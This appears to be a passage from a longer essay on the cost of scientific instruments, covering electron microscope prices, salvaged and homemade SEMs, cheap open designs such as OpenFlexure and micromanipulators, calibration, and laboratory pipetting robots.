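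If an order costs $15 with postage, a $270 printer pays for itself after 18 orders, not counting filament and time. A $4,000 mill that replaces $60 orders pays for itself after 67. Buying makes sense for people who print every week or want to test several versions in a day, while mail order suits people who only occasionally need a metal part.

A mail-order company can also refuse an order. It receives the design, the payment and a delivery address, and its staff or software can check the file before making anything. When someone prints at home from a memory card, nobody else sees the file.

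## Electron microscopes

Electron microscopes have not fallen in price the way 3D printers have. In 2026 the cheapest new scanning electron microscope (SEM) with a published price costs $49,995, about the same as Hitachi's first desktop model cost in 2005. No one has yet simplified the SEM the way RepRap simplified the 3D printer without losing most of the microscope's resolution. Some hobbyists now own electron microscopes, mainly because universities and companies get rid of old ones.

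### How an SEM forms an image

Light waves are too long to show details much smaller than about 200 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Electrons also behave as waves, and a higher accelerating voltage gives them a shorter wavelength:

wavelength in nanometres ≈ 1.23 / √voltage

At 15,000 volts, a common setting for a small SEM, the electrons' wavelength is 0.01 nanometres, about 50,000 times shorter than that of green light. In practice, the width of the beam where it meets the sample usually limits an SEM's resolution.

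The electrons come from a source at the top of a metal tube, the column. In most cheap SEMs the source is a bent tungsten wire that gives off electrons when it is hot, and a high voltage pulls them down the column. Magnetic lenses focus the beam to a fine spot, and scan coils sweep the spot across the sample in lines. Some electrons bounce back from the sample (backscattered electrons), and the beam knocks others out of the sample's surface (secondary electrons). A detector measures how many arrive from each point, which sets the brightness of the matching dot in the image.

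The magnification is the width of the picture divided by the width of the area scanned. If the beam sweeps a line 0.1 mm long and the screen shows it 100 mm wide, the magnification is 1,000. Scanning a smaller area raises the magnification, but the picture gets no sharper once the beam is wider than the distance between the points it scans.

A fine beam needs precisely machined lenses and very steady electronics. A lens bends slow electrons more than fast ones, so if their energy varies, the spot blurs:

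blur = 2 × C × (ΔE / E) × β

Here C depends on the lens, ΔE / E is the relative variation in the electrons' energy, and β is half the angle at which the beam converges. In *Concept and Demonstration of a Low-cost Compact Electron Microscope*, Kuzyk, Dimitrakopoulos and Nojeh (2025) applied the formula to an SEM they had built at the University of British Columbia (UBC). Its voltage varied by 9 volts in 30,000, which blurred the spot by 32 nanometres. That hardly mattered because the spot was already a few hundred nanometres wide. In a microscope with a 5-nanometre spot, the same blur would ruin the image, so the manufacturer has to pay for a much steadier voltage supply.

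An electron microscope needs a vacuum because air scatters the beam, and the vacuum adds to the cost. The pressure has to be about a million times lower than atmospheric pressure, as the engineer Ben Krasnow explains in *My Scanning Electron Microscope*. A tungsten wire works as the electron source at that pressure. Field-emission sources, which draw electrons from a very sharp tip and give a finer beam, need a pressure at least ten thousand times lower still, so they require more pumps and better seals.

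In a TEM the electrons pass through the sample, and lenses below it form the image. A good TEM can show rows of atoms. It typically runs at 100,000 to 300,000 volts, which requires a taller column and bulkier insulation. The sample usually has to be less than 100 nanometres thick. Price aside, a TEM is harder to use than an SEM because cutting or freezing a sample that thin takes a lot of practice.

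### The price of a new SEM

Hitachi High-Tech's *新型の卓上顕微鏡「TM-1000」Miniscopeを新発売* (2005) announced a desktop SEM at a standard price of ¥4.95 million, then about $48,000. By 2009 the yen had risen, and the same sum was worth about $53,000. Adding freight and a dealer's margin makes an American price of about $60,000 that year plausible.

The dealer JH Technologies offers a complete EM-40 system from the Korean company Coxem for under $66,000 (*Tabletop Electron Microscopes (SEM)*). The simpler EM-30N is cheaper. JH Technologies also offered the EM-30 Education for $49,995 in a promotion that ran until the end of July 2026 (*Coxem EM-30 Education Table-top SEM $49,995*).

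| Machine | Price at the time | In 2026 dollars, roughly | Highest magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi TM-1000, Japan, 2005 | $48,000 | $82,000 | 10,000× |
| Hitachi TM-1000, United States, 2009 | $60,000 | $93,000 | 10,000× |
| Coxem EM-40, around 2025 | under $66,000 | under $68,000 | 150,000× |
| Coxem EM-30N, 2026 | $49,995 | $49,995 | 150,000× |

The lowest price has barely changed in 21 years, but after inflation it has fallen by about 40%, or a little over 2% a year. Some of that fall is due to the promotion, which took up to 15% off the list price. The newer machine is also better, because it comes with a detector for secondary electrons, which show fine surface texture, while the TM-1000 detected only backscattered ones. It has fifteen times the magnification but doesn't show fifteen times as much detail, because detail depends on resolution.

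Chinese companies have not yet made electron microscopes much cheaper, as they did with 3D printers. *Understanding the Cost of Scanning Electron Microscopy (SEM)*, a guide by the Chinese manufacturer CIQTEK, gives a price of $50,000 to $100,000 for an entry-level machine, about the same as elsewhere. Chinese desktop models can have good specifications. For example, 泽攸科技's *ZEM20 台式扫描电镜* advertises a resolution of 4 nanometres. When Shanghai's environmental monitoring centre wanted a small SEM to study microscopic algae, its tender (上海市环境监测中心, *采购需求*) set a ceiling of 1 million yuan, about $140,000. The winning bid may have been much lower, but the centre probably wouldn't have budgeted so much if it had known of a suitable $20,000 machine.

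Extra detectors can cost more than the basic microscope. Many buyers also want to know which chemical elements a sample contains, and an X-ray detector can identify them. The dealer JH Technologies puts a high-end desktop SEM at $70,000 to $80,000 without this detector and $100,000 to $125,000 with it. In autumn 2026, its *SEM Demo system 20% demo discount* listed a fully equipped EM-40 at $202,000, three times the list price of the basic system. Even the lightly used demonstration unit cost $139,000.

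The small market helps explain why prices have stayed high. In 2005 Hitachi hoped to sell 100 of its desktop microscopes in the first year and, after three years, 300 a year. Hitachi's *TM Series Tabletop Microscopes* put total sales at just over 3,300 by January 2016, and Hitachi High-Tech (2024) was still aiming for a total of 6,000, which is about as many 3D printers as one Shenzhen factory makes in two days.

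Going from 3,300 machines to 6,000 is less than one doubling. At Wright's 20% learning rate it would lower the cost by about 17%. Getting from $50,000 to $1,000 would take 17.5 more doublings, or

6,000 × 2^17.5 ≈ 1.1 billion microscopes

No one will sell a billion electron microscopes, so a price that low would need a different design.

### Learning to use one

Desktop SEMs have become much easier to operate. The TM-1000 was ready in about three minutes, compared with 20 for a conventional SEM, and adjusted its focus and brightness automatically. Its replacement filaments came already centred, so the owner didn't have to do the fiddly job of aligning them. On the more expensive of Hitachi's 2024 models, an experienced user can save a series of stage movements, magnifications and exposures that a beginner can repeat with one click. The microscope also monitors the filament's condition to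 prevent it from failing during a job. According to JH Technologies, even middle-school pupils can use a desktop SEM with supervision.

These features replace much of the skill needed to run the machine, but less of the skill needed to prepare samples. A sample that does not conduct electricity collects charge from the beam, which distorts the picture. Some desktop models leave a little gas in the chamber to carry the charge away. Otherwise, the operator coats the sample with metal. Wet biological samples can shrivel in the vacuum. The usual remedy, as Krasnow describes, is to replace the water with alcohol, replace the alcohol with liquid carbon dioxide under pressure, and heat the carbon dioxide until it has no surface tension to crush the sample.

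People who cannot prepare samples themselves can pay someone to do it. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's price list, *Electron Microscopy Research* (2025), includes $55.57 for a drying run and $39.36 for a metal coating. At those prices, preparation is a much smaller obstacle than buying a microscope. Help with interpreting the image is harder to buy by the hour, because a beginner may not realise that a bright edge comes from charging and not from the sample.

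### Second-hand and homemade microscopes

Anderson's *Electron Microscope Price, including Cost of 50 Different Models* lists used electron microscopes at $2,500 to $550,000, depending on their condition. Some are free. These prices can be used to compare building a microscope with salvaging one.

Krasnow built his electron microscope in his home workshop in about 2011. Popular Science's *You Built What?!* reported that it took him 100 hours and $1,500, after he had spent a few weeks teaching himself the physics. He made lenses from copper pipe and Teflon, and used car spark plugs to carry the high voltage into the vacuum chamber. One of his two pumps was a $150 model for servicing air conditioners. He took apart one oscilloscope to steer the beam and displayed the picture on another. When the beam missed the sample, he moved a fridge magnet around the outside of the chamber until the beam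 was in the right place, then taped the magnet down.

Krasnow's SEM worked, but it magnified only about 50×, less than any school light microscope can. He hoped that a digital version costing less than $2,000 would be good enough for research. Fourteen years later, Kuzyk and colleagues still described it as rare for an individual to try to build an SEM.

The second case comes from a hobbyist's blog post, also called *My Scanning Electron Microscope*. The writer paid about €4,500, including fees, for a 1986 Zeiss DSM-950 at a bankruptcy auction. It had cost around 320,000 Deutschmarks (about €164,000) in 1987 and weighed more than 900 kg. The writer and two friends fixed leaks in its water cooling. One of its screens started smoking and failed, and they gave up on the other after one of them got an electric shock from it. They got a picture through a cheap video capture card, but none of them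 had used an SEM before, and they struggled to make sense of the first blurred images. They had no service manual, but they did have circuit diagrams, which Zeiss still sells, and a long discussion on a German electronics forum.

The third machine, a JEOL JSM-5200, was on its way to the scrapyard when the maker of the YouTube channel ProjectsInFlight rescued and repaired it. Posch (2026), in *Converting A Scanning Electron Microscope Into A TEM Is Surprisingly Easy*, describes how the owner then adapted it to record electrons passing through a sample. Adapters that let an SEM do this are simple but expensive, so he machined his own to fit a gap of less than 14 mm. Electrons that get through the sample hit an angled metal surface below it, which sends a signal to the microscope's ordinary detector, while a shield blocks the electrons that come off the top. The first image, of gold nanoparticles,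 was poor because the shield was too low. With a taller shield, he got clear images of the structures inside a mosquito's wing.

The machine is still an SEM and works at a much lower voltage than a proper TEM, so it will not show rows of atoms. He next wants to image biological cells, and the difficult part will be preparing the samples.

These cases suggest that salvaging an old microscope gives a hobbyist a much better instrument than building one. Krasnow's parts cost about a third as much as the Zeiss, but the Zeiss buyer got a professional instrument. Hobbyists who make chips at home also rely on old SEMs to inspect their work.

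Even a free electron microscope can be hard to install and maintain. Make:'s *Zen and the Art of Microscope Maintenance* describes how Tom Sanfilippo, a software engineer, got a broken LEO 982 from Harvard for the cost of moving it. It had probably sold for half a million dollars when new. It needed three kilowatts of power, cooling water, compressed air and nitrogen, which a large community workshop in Massachusetts could mostly provide. Sanfilippo replaced one pump, rebuilt another, and blew a set of fuses by plugging in a cable backwards. The microscope worked until somebody disconnected its water hose while he was away, and the overheating damaged the electron gun. He had no instructions for replacing the gun, so he worked out each step himself.

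Sanfilippo succeeded, but he had already trained on Harvard's microscopes, and the LEO's former caretaker said that even he himself would probably have consulted a service engineer. Other groups did not want the trouble, and price was clearly not their obstacle. Sudo Room, a hackerspace in Oakland, had no particular use for an SEM it was offered, and Noisebridge in San Francisco threw its own away.

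The second-hand trade also makes it harder to control who has an SEM, because owners can sell one without involving the manufacturer. Manufacturers keep more influence over advanced machines, whose owners need specialised parts. In May 2026 the hobbyist chip photographer ZeptoBars (2026) announced the arrival of an FEI Versa 3D, which can resolve one-nanometre details, and expected "quite significant expenses" for maintaining its electron source. But parts are also sold second-hand, and Sanfilippo found his replacement electron gun at a steep discount.

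### What five years of ownership costs

Suppose a small laboratory uses a desktop SEM for 200 hours a year and values its staff's time at $50 an hour. A new EM-30N costs $50,000 and has a two-year warranty. JH Technologies values the second year of the warranty at $6,000, so at that rate three more years would cost $18,000.

The example of a used machine is a refurbished TM-1000. UAH's *Refurbished Electron Microscope (B002457)* (2016), a record of bids to the University of Alabama in Huntsville, lists one at $20,300 delivered. Its warranty covered only labour and lasted 90 days, so the table allows $3,000 a year for repairs and 20 hours a year for the owner to trace faults. The table also assumes that each machine, new or used, needs $500 of filaments and supplies a year, and that the used one takes longer to learn because no dealer provides training.

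| Cost over five years | Used TM-1000 | New EM-30N |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and delivery | $20,300 | $50,000 |
| Repairs or service cover | $15,000 | $18,000 |
| Owner's time on faults | $5,000 | $0 |
| Filaments and supplies | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Training (40 or 16 hours) | $2,000 | $800 |
| Operator's time (1,000 hours) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $94,800 | $121,300 |

The used microscope is 59% cheaper to buy but only 22% cheaper to own. The purchase price makes up only 41% of the new microscope's total cost. The repair bill is the least certain figure. Someone like Sanfilippo might spend much less, while a laboratory that had to call an engineer for every fault could spend more on repairs than it saved by buying used.

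The alternative is to rent a microscope, which at the Nebraska centre costs $70.60 an hour for people who operate it themselves and $140.07 with staff assistance. At the lower rate, 1,000 hours would cost $70,600, almost exactly what the new SEM costs excluding the operator's time. The used one becomes cheaper than renting at about 130 hours a year. Renting makes more sense for someone who needs a few images a month, provided that a nearby university accepts outside customers at a similar rate.

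### Attempts at a much cheaper design

A group at UBC has spent years trying to make the SEM cheap, as RepRap did for the 3D printer. In about 2019, Kuzyk, Blankenburg and colleagues, working with Stanford University, set out to design one that a factory could eventually sell for a hundredth of the usual price (*AweSEM*). Their main idea was to get rid of the expensive pumps by sealing the beam in a permanent vacuum, as in an old television tube. The electrons leave through a window 20 nanometres thick and hit a sample just outside. The microscope scans by moving the sample with the image stabiliser from a camera lens, rather than by steering the beam.

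The air outside the window scatters the beam. Kuzyk and colleagues later estimated that only about 1% of the electrons in a 15,000-volt beam would remain unscattered after crossing such a window and 0.05 mm of air. At a tenth of atmospheric pressure the share would be 10%, so a simple pump for the sample would help a great deal. Early images showed a metal mesh with a spacing of 42 micrometres, coarse enough to see with a magnifying glass. *Low-cost scanning electron microscope* (Kuzyk, 2020) described a complete prototype that could show micrometre-scale details.

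The 2025 version returned to a pumped column and performed much better. Its electron source is a "forest" of carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes standing side by side. When a small laser shines on the forest, the heat stays in the illuminated spot, which becomes hot enough to emit electrons. This source needs less power than a tungsten wire and tolerates a poorer vacuum. A pair of ring magnets replaces the main lens, ordinary silicon diodes serve as the detector, and the user moves the sample by hand. The parts came from a student workshop where errors could exceed a millimetre.

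The microscope cost about $5,000 without its pump, and the group thinks simpler parts could cut this almost in half. They used a laboratory pumping station, which can cost more than the rest of the microscope, but they say it was far more powerful than necessary. They measured the beam at 310 nanometres wide and claim a resolution better than one micrometre. They also built a second microscope that performed just as well. One electron source ran for more than 300 hours without a noticeable loss of quality.

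A good light microscope can show finer detail than this. The cheap SEM's advantage is its depth of focus of several hundred micrometres, which keeps an insect's whole head sharp. It can also image a fresh leaf without drying or coating it. The group suggests that adding an iron part or a second lens could improve the resolution to tens of nanometres. Until somebody does so, the $5,000 SEM can do only part of what a $50,000 desktop SEM can. An atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a sharp tip, is another possible way to see fine detail.

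Kuzyk and colleagues write that mass-producing a sealed version for less than $1,000 apiece "appears feasible", because factories used to make television tubes in much the same way. The team's sealed tubes have worked in early tests, but a factory would need far more customers than the SEM market has ever had.

For now, anyone who wants one has to build it. UBC's *Electron source and microscope* offers the design documents with a free licence for non-commercial use. The electron source is patented and nobody may sell copies without a separate agreement, so the design is not fully open hardware. UBC also requires builders to have expertise in lasers, nanomaterials, high voltage and X-rays, which the beam produces when it hits metal. Christopher Halseth's *Development of a Low-Cost Electron Microscope for Educational Purposes* (Portland State University, 2025) takes a similar approach with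 a simple modular instrument for teaching.

NanoMi, a more ambitious open design from Canada's National Research Council, is meant to work as an SEM or a TEM. The council's *NanoMi transmission electron microscope* gives the design's targets as 50,000 volts and a resolution of 10 nanometres. The designers wanted a laboratory to be able to build one for about $50,000 and a year of a student's time. The microscope uses standard vacuum parts, and its column comes out in one piece so that users can modify it on a bench. The team reported a first SEM version in 2021 and further progress in 2023, but the 10-nanometre figure is still a target. Someone who only wants pictures would do better to buy an EM-30N for the same money. NanoMi makes more sense for researchers who want to try experiments that a commercial microscope does not allow, as von Hippel's user inventors did.

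### Cheaper microscopes for protein structures

The largest real fall in price has come in cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, a form of TEM that biologists use to find the shapes of proteins. They cool a thin film of protein solution so quickly that the water freezes into a glassy solid instead of ice crystals. They then photograph thousands of copies of the protein, and software combines the faint images into a three-dimensional structure.

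According to StatNano (2023), a top electron microscope costs at least $5 million, the building that houses it can cost almost as much, and running it costs thousands of dollars a day. These microscopes accelerate electrons through 300,000 volts. The field moved to high voltages partly because the available detectors worked badly at lower ones, but electrons accelerated through about 100,000 volts give more information about a protein for the same amount of radiation damage.

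Researchers at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, showed that they could find protein structures at the lower voltage (Naydenova, McMullan and colleagues, *CryoEM at 100 keV*, 2019). They then built a microscope for the purpose (McMullan, Naydenova and colleagues, *Structure determination by cryoEM at 100 keV*, 2023). It combines a new electron source, a modified lens and a fast detector that registers each electron as it arrives. Its voltage stays steady to within a tenth of a volt in 100,000, about 300 times better than in UBC's cheap SEM. Because the voltage is lower, the source does not need sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas used as insulation.

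The prototype cost $500,000 to build, a tenth of the price of a top instrument, although a manufacturer would add its own costs and profit. The team determined the structures of eleven molecules, each from a single day of images, at resolutions between 0.26 and 0.45 nanometres, which was good enough to build models of the atoms. A 300,000-volt microscope with the same number of images did only 10–25% better. The 300,000-volt microscope is also much faster, because the prototype's operator took about 60 images an hour by hand and the prototype's detector had a sixteenth as many pixels. Still, this is close to a tenfold fall in price for the same performance, and desktop SEMs have not come near that in two decades.

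Other groups have since found more ways to save money. *High-resolution cryo-EM using a common LaB6 120-keV electron microscope* reports a resolution of 0.265 nanometres for one protein on an ordinary 120,000-volt TEM with a new detector. Many universities already own such microscopes and would need to buy only the upgrade. *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope* describes a laboratory that studies viruses with a 100,000-volt machine. Researchers in Japan have built another low-voltage instrument, which OIST's *Seeing with electrons* describes as cheaper and simpler to use.

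Half a million dollars is still far more than a hobbyist or a small college can afford. But a biology department with its own microscope could check samples sooner as well as save on fees. McMullan and colleagues say that the quality of the frozen sample now limits cryo-EM more than anything else. A researcher who uses a distant shared facility may wait weeks to find out that a sample was bad. On the Cambridge prototype, a new sample is ready to view in about 15 minutes, so a researcher can freeze, check and improve several in one morning.

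## Precision measurement and positioning

A workshop can make a part no more reliably than it can check it. Suppose a shaft has to be 10 mm across, give or take 0.01 mm, and the workshop's only gauge can be wrong by 0.02 mm. The machinist may make plenty of good shafts but cannot tell them from the bad ones. With a gauge that is wrong by at most 0.004 mm, the machinist can safely accept any shaft that reads within

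0.01 − 0.004 = 0.006 mm

of the target, although this means throwing some good ones away. Owners of cheap mills and printers therefore need good measuring tools too.

### Resolution, repeatability and accuracy

Resolution is the smallest change that an instrument can make or detect. Repeatability is how closely its results agree when it does the same thing again, and accuracy is how close they come to the true value. Suppose that two stages each try five times to move 100 micrometres:

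| Stage | Resolution | Distance moved (micrometres) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 micrometres | 104.9, 105.0, 105.1, 105.0, 105.0 | 105 |
| B | 1 micrometre | 98, 103, 100, 97, 102 | 100 |

Stage A has fine resolution and repeats well, but it is inaccurate because it always moves about 5% too far. An owner who knows this can correct it by dividing every command by 1.05. Stage B is right on average, but a single move can miss by 3 micrometres, and its owner can't correct for this because the error changes each time.

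Advertised resolution can mean very little. Skyforest (2026), in *A 3D Printed Microscope Stage For Accurate Motion*, describes a stage by Ali Azadbakht whose motor takes 200 steps per turn. Its driver circuit divides each step into 256, and each turn of the screw moves the stage 0.5 mm, so the smallest command is

0.5 mm / (200 × 256) = 9.77 nanometres

In tests, the smallest useful movement was 2.5 to 4 micrometres, at least 250 times the distance expected from one divided motor step. A full step would give 2.5 micrometres, so dividing the steps added almost no precision. The likely cause is friction, which can hold a screw still until the motor pushes hard enough to make it jump.

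### Bending instead of sliding

Most stages slide on rails or bearings, which need smooth, closely fitting surfaces that a filament printer can't make. A flexure is a thin section that bends instead, like the hinge on the lid of a shampoo bottle, so it has no loose joint to rattle and no sliding surfaces to rub. Plastic suits flexures because it bends further than metal. *A one-piece 3D printed flexure translation stage for open-source microscopy* (Sharkey, Foo and colleagues, 2015) describes a whole stage printed this way, with its motion controlled to less than a micrometre over a range of 8 × 8 × 4 mm.

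Meng, Harrington and colleagues (2019), in *The OpenFlexure Block Stage*, combined flexures with cheap geared motors. Gears give 8,192 motor steps for each turn of a screw, and levers reduce the screw's 0.5 mm of travel per turn to 0.1 mm at the platform. Each step should therefore move the platform

0.1 mm / 8,192 = 12.2 nanometres

The first laboratory measured 12.4 nanometres along one axis. *A low-cost confocal microscope for the undergraduate lab* (2023) reports 12.1 nanometres for a copy built by another laboratory. The difference is within the margin of error, so the design seems to be reproducible.

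The smallest movement that Meng and colleagues could see was about 60 nanometres, or roughly five steps. On moves shorter than one turn of the screw, the step size varied by about 20%, perhaps because the screw was not quite straight in its mount. The platform also swings in a slight arc, so moving it 1 mm sideways shifts it by up to 50 micrometres in another direction. In an ordinary laboratory it drifted by an average of 1.6 micrometres over 16 hours, which is about typical for a commercial Newport stage.

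One test of the stage was to line up an optical fibre with a laser beam, where an error of a few hundred nanometres can lose much of the light. Doing this by hand takes from fifteen minutes to over an hour. After a rough alignment by hand, software moved the fibre and measured the light coming through until it found the brightest point, which took about 20 minutes. Commercial machines that do this usually cost about a hundred times as much as the stage. The stage needs very little absolute accuracy for this job, because the software finds the right position by measuring the light.

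### The OpenFlexure microscope

The same kind of mechanism moves the sample and adjusts the focus in the OpenFlexure microscope, an open-hardware light microscope. The physicist Richard Bowman recalls in *High spec open source microscopy for all* that he began the project one Friday afternoon by printing a focusing stage on his laboratory's £400 printer. *Robotic microscopy for everyone* (Collins, Knapper and colleagues, 2020) gives the microscope's step sizes as 50 nanometres for focusing and 70 nanometres for sideways movement. With a good lens, the microscope shows details as small as about 480 nanometres, close to the limit that the wavelength of light sets for that lens.

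The microscope uses its camera as feedback for focusing. As the focus changes, software tracks the file size of each compressed video frame. Sharp images contain more detail and make larger files, so the largest file marks the best focus. Focusing this way takes three to four seconds, which lets the microscope refocus at every position as it scans a slide. It also corrects for drift during experiments that last for days, when the mechanism can move by tens of micrometres.

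*Utilization of accessible resources in the fabrication of an affordable, portable, high-resolution microscope* describes a device that a team in the Philippines built from local parts for about $310 in December 2022, not counting labour or electricity. Nearly half of that was for a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. Printing took 52 hours and assembly about one. According to Popular Science's *The world's first 3D-printed microscope costs only $60 to build*, a version from the University of Strathclyde saves more money by printing the lenses too.

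A commercial microscope with a motorised stage costs upwards of £30,000, according to The MagPi's *OpenFlexure Microscope*. In *Saving 99.5%* (2018), a researcher reports being quoted about £12,000 just to motorise the sideways movement of a microscope the laboratory already had. The OpenFlexure microscope is roughly a hundred times cheaper, but its stage moves only 12 mm and carries only light samples. The comparison is fairest for jobs such as looking for malaria parasites in blood, where the OpenFlexure's images are about as good as those from the manual microscopes clinics use.

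Repairs add to the saving. A speaker in FOSDEM's *The OpenFlexure Microscope* (2025) called long-term maintenance the largest cost of keeping a microscope running, and gave €15,000 as the price of replacing one piece. A local workshop can reprint a broken OpenFlexure part. Building the microscope in the first place is harder, and an American builder writing in *Replication team* found that finding the parts was a major share of the work. Kits solve much of this problem, and the vendor behind *Build your own OFM* sells one for €300. Stirling, Knapper and colleagues report in *OpenFlexure Microscope v7.0* (2023) that people had built thousands of the microscopes in over 40 countries.

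### An open micromanipulator

A micromanipulator moves a probe, fibre or sample in three directions under a microscope. MIT Technology Review (2004) reported that machines that did this with nanometre precision cost tens of thousands of dollars. A hobbyist known as Diffraction Limited has published a design, the Open Micro-Manipulator, that uses 3D-printed parts and ordinary stepper motors. Its *Bill of Materials (BOM)* has no prices, but the parts would probably cost between $100 and $200.

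Three motors turn cranks, which push a platform through long rods with ball joints at both ends. This gives 23 mm of travel in each direction, much more than a flexure stage of similar size. A magnetic sensor on each motor measures how far it has turned, and the controller corrects the error thousands of times a second. The sensor alone was too coarse, so the designer fixed a row of small magnets with alternating poles to each crank. A small turn of the crank now rotates the magnetic field at the sensor much further, which makes the reading about 30 times finer.

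*Designing An Open Source Micro-Manipulator* (Hackaday, 2025) describes a 3D-printed micro-manipulator that has a resolution of about 50 nanometres and traced the outline of a toy boat inside a square 20 micrometres wide. It had to run slowly because heat from the motors makes the parts expand. In *Open Micro-Manipulator* (0x23), the designer warns that absolute accuracy is "significantly worse" and gives no figure for repeatability. One Hackaday reader suggested that uneven magnets would make the device accurate over a couple of millimetres but wildly inaccurate elsewhere. Coward, in *This 3D-Printed Micro Manipulator Can Achieve Accurate Sub-Micron Movement*, also recommends it for moves relative to a starting point, which is enough for someone who watches the probe through a microscope while moving it.

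Version 4.0, which came out by March 2026, has better ball joints and a reliable way to make all the rods the same length. *An Open Micro-Maniplulator Improved* (Williams, 2026) reported in October that the project had also updated its software and instructions.

Building a micro-manipulator still takes skill. rahix and anuejn (2026), in *Open Micro-Manipulator*, logged a build that began on 31 July. Their motor shafts were too short, their magnets were in the wrong place, and they had printed an outdated mount. Eight weeks later they could use the machine to look at a chip, but it tended to pull its rods off when it searched for its starting position. Their partly outdated version lacked a steel pin, mentioned in the setup guide, that limits the joints' movement. Some of the trouble came from designing their own circuit board, but a beginner who could not rewrite the software might have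 given up in the first week.

### Atomic force microscopes

An atomic force microscope (AFM) scans a surface with a very sharp tip on the end of a tiny flexible arm. In a common method, the arm vibrates, and the vibration weakens as the tip gets close to the surface. A feedback circuit raises or lowers the tip to keep the vibration constant, and a computer records the height at each of thousands of points to map the surface, sometimes showing details smaller than a nanometre. Unlike most electron microscopes, an AFM needs no vacuum and measures height directly.

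Ben Krasnow, who built a scanning electron microscope at home, got to use an atomic force microscope in 2026. *Seeing Bacteria, Nanoprisms, And More With An Atomic Force Microscope* (Beckendorf, 2026) describes Krasnow's images of bacteria, silver nanoprisms and a plastic filter. Krasnow grew the bacteria, washed them in a centrifuge and stuck them to a silicon wafer with a thin layer of gelatine. Even a skilled amateur with access to the instrument had to do a good deal of laboratory work to get useful results from it.

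Beckendorf also points to several homemade AFMs, but the one that can resolve individual atoms is actually a scanning tunnelling microscope. This simpler relative of the AFM measures a small electric current between the tip and the sample, so it works only on materials that conduct. This homemade one shows that an amateur can control a tip finely enough to see atoms, but not that a homemade AFM can do the same on bacteria or plastic.

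Research groups have worked on cheaper versions of the expensive parts. Liao, Werner and colleagues' *Low-cost, open-source XYZ nanopositioner for high-precision analytical applications* describes a positioner with long travel and nanoscale resolution. Instructables' *Hacking Linear Slides Into Centimeter Range* explains how to build it and lists atomic force microscopy (AFM) among its tested uses. En-Te Hwu, one of its designers, has also made atomic force microscopes from the laser heads of DVD players, which already contain the optics for sensing small changes in distance. A commercial research AFM typically costs $100,000 or more. That price includes a calibrated scanner, protection from vibration, automatic control of the tip's approach and technical support. A homemade one can produce a good picture of a suitable sample, but its owner has to take care of all this alone.

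### Why electronic instruments became cheap

An oscilloscope graphs how a voltage changes over time. In 1997 the American company Tektronix sold its two-channel TDS 210 for about $1,000. By 2015 the Chinese company Rigol was selling the four-channel DS1054Z for about $400. The older model could follow slightly faster signals, at 60 million cycles a second compared with 50 million, but the newer one cost nearly three-quarters less after adjusting for inflation.

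Network analysers have become much cheaper. A network analyser sends a signal into an antenna, cable or filter and measures how much comes back or gets through at each frequency. Laboratory models cost tens of thousands of dollars in the 1990s. In 2019 hobbyists could buy the pocket-sized NanoVNA for about $50. It is far less sensitive than a laboratory model, and the original version only covered frequencies up to 900 MHz, but it is good enough to tune an amateur radio antenna.

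Mass-produced chips made the difference. If a chip costs F to design and m to make, and the manufacturer sells N of them, each one costs

F / N + m

A chip that costs $10 million to design adds $10,000 to the price of each instrument if only 1,000 instruments use it, but $1 if ten million products do. The NanoVNA, a network analyser, uses chips meant for other products, including a clock generator for digital equipment and a converter for audio. Production of those chips had already doubled many times before anyone put them in a network analyser. Electron microscopes have no similar source of cheap lenses, because no consumer product uses electron lenses.

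The NanoVNA comes with small reference parts that its owner attaches before taking measurements. One is a 50-ohm load, which should reflect no signal. If the load is really 52 ohms, the analyser will use 52 ohms as its zero-reflection reference and report a reflection of about 2% from a true 50-ohm cable every time.

### Calibration and traceability

Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a standard whose value is known more accurately. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of such comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, links it to a national or international standard. Meng and colleagues set the scale of their images with a glass test chart marked with lines of known width. If the chart had been 1% too large, every distance they reported would have been wrong by 1%, and repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error.

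Calibration prices have not fallen the way electronics prices have, because a technician still has to do much of the work with expensive standards. An accredited laboratory typically charges from about $50 for a simple hand tool to a few hundred dollars for an oscilloscope. At $200 a year, five years of calibration would add $1,000 to the cost of either oscilloscope, bringing the $400 Rigol to $1,400 and the $1,000 Tektronix to $2,000. The Rigol's 60% saving on the purchase would shrink to 30% overall. A single calibration of a $50 network analyser would probably cost more than the instrument.

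Most hobbyists can do without highly accurate measurements. Someone who makes both a shaft and the hole it fits into can measure them with the same faulty gauge and still get a good fit. Someone repairing a radio usually wants to know whether a signal is there, so a 3% error hardly matters. A hobbyist who needs more accuracy can check a measuring tool against an inexpensive gauge block, a piece of steel or ceramic of known length.

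A manufacturer can't rely on this if its parts have to fit another company's, because the two companies' gauges won't be wrong by the same amount. Customers in aerospace and medicine often demand traceable records as well. Microscopes used to diagnose disease are in-vitro diagnostic devices, which face regulations very similar to those for medical devices, according to OpenFlexure's *Medical Certification FAQ*. Version 7 of the OpenFlexure microscope has built-in routines to calibrate its motion and check its image quality, which should help local manufacturers make consistent copies, though they still have to get their products certified.

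Calibration laboratories would be a poor control point, however, because an instrument works just as well without a certificate, and a person making a few devices for private use has no customer asking for one.

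## Pipetting robots and self-driving laboratories

A 3D printer has much of what a laboratory robot needs, because its motors can repeatedly move a tool to the same place. *Hacking 3D printers as laboratory robots* (Baas, Carson and Saggiomo, 2025) describes a microscope mounted on a converted printer whose position varied by only about 4 micrometres over 58 moves. Other researchers have replaced the hot nozzle with a pipette to make working liquid handlers for a few hundred dollars. Meanwhile, the best-known cheap commercial robot has become much more expensive.

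### What a liquid handler has to do

A common laboratory plate has 96 wells, each about 7 mm across. To fill a well, a robot moves a pipette tip into the liquid, draws up (aspirates) the right volume, moves to the well and releases (dispenses) the liquid. It must also keep liquids from contaminating one another, usually by discarding the tip and picking up a new one.

Getting the position right is the easiest part. *An Open Source Computer Vision and Machine Learning Framework* (Logan, Dudash and Negrón, 2026) describes a robot arm made from less than $500 of parts that can miss its target by about 1 mm, which is far less precise than a 3D printer's frame. That is accurate enough for a 7 mm well but not always for touching a small colony of bacteria, which the arm was built to do.

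Volume is harder to control, because drops cling to the tip, air bubbles take up space and thick liquids flow slowly. The usual measure of a robot's consistency is the coefficient of variation, or CV:

CV = standard deviation / average volume × 100%

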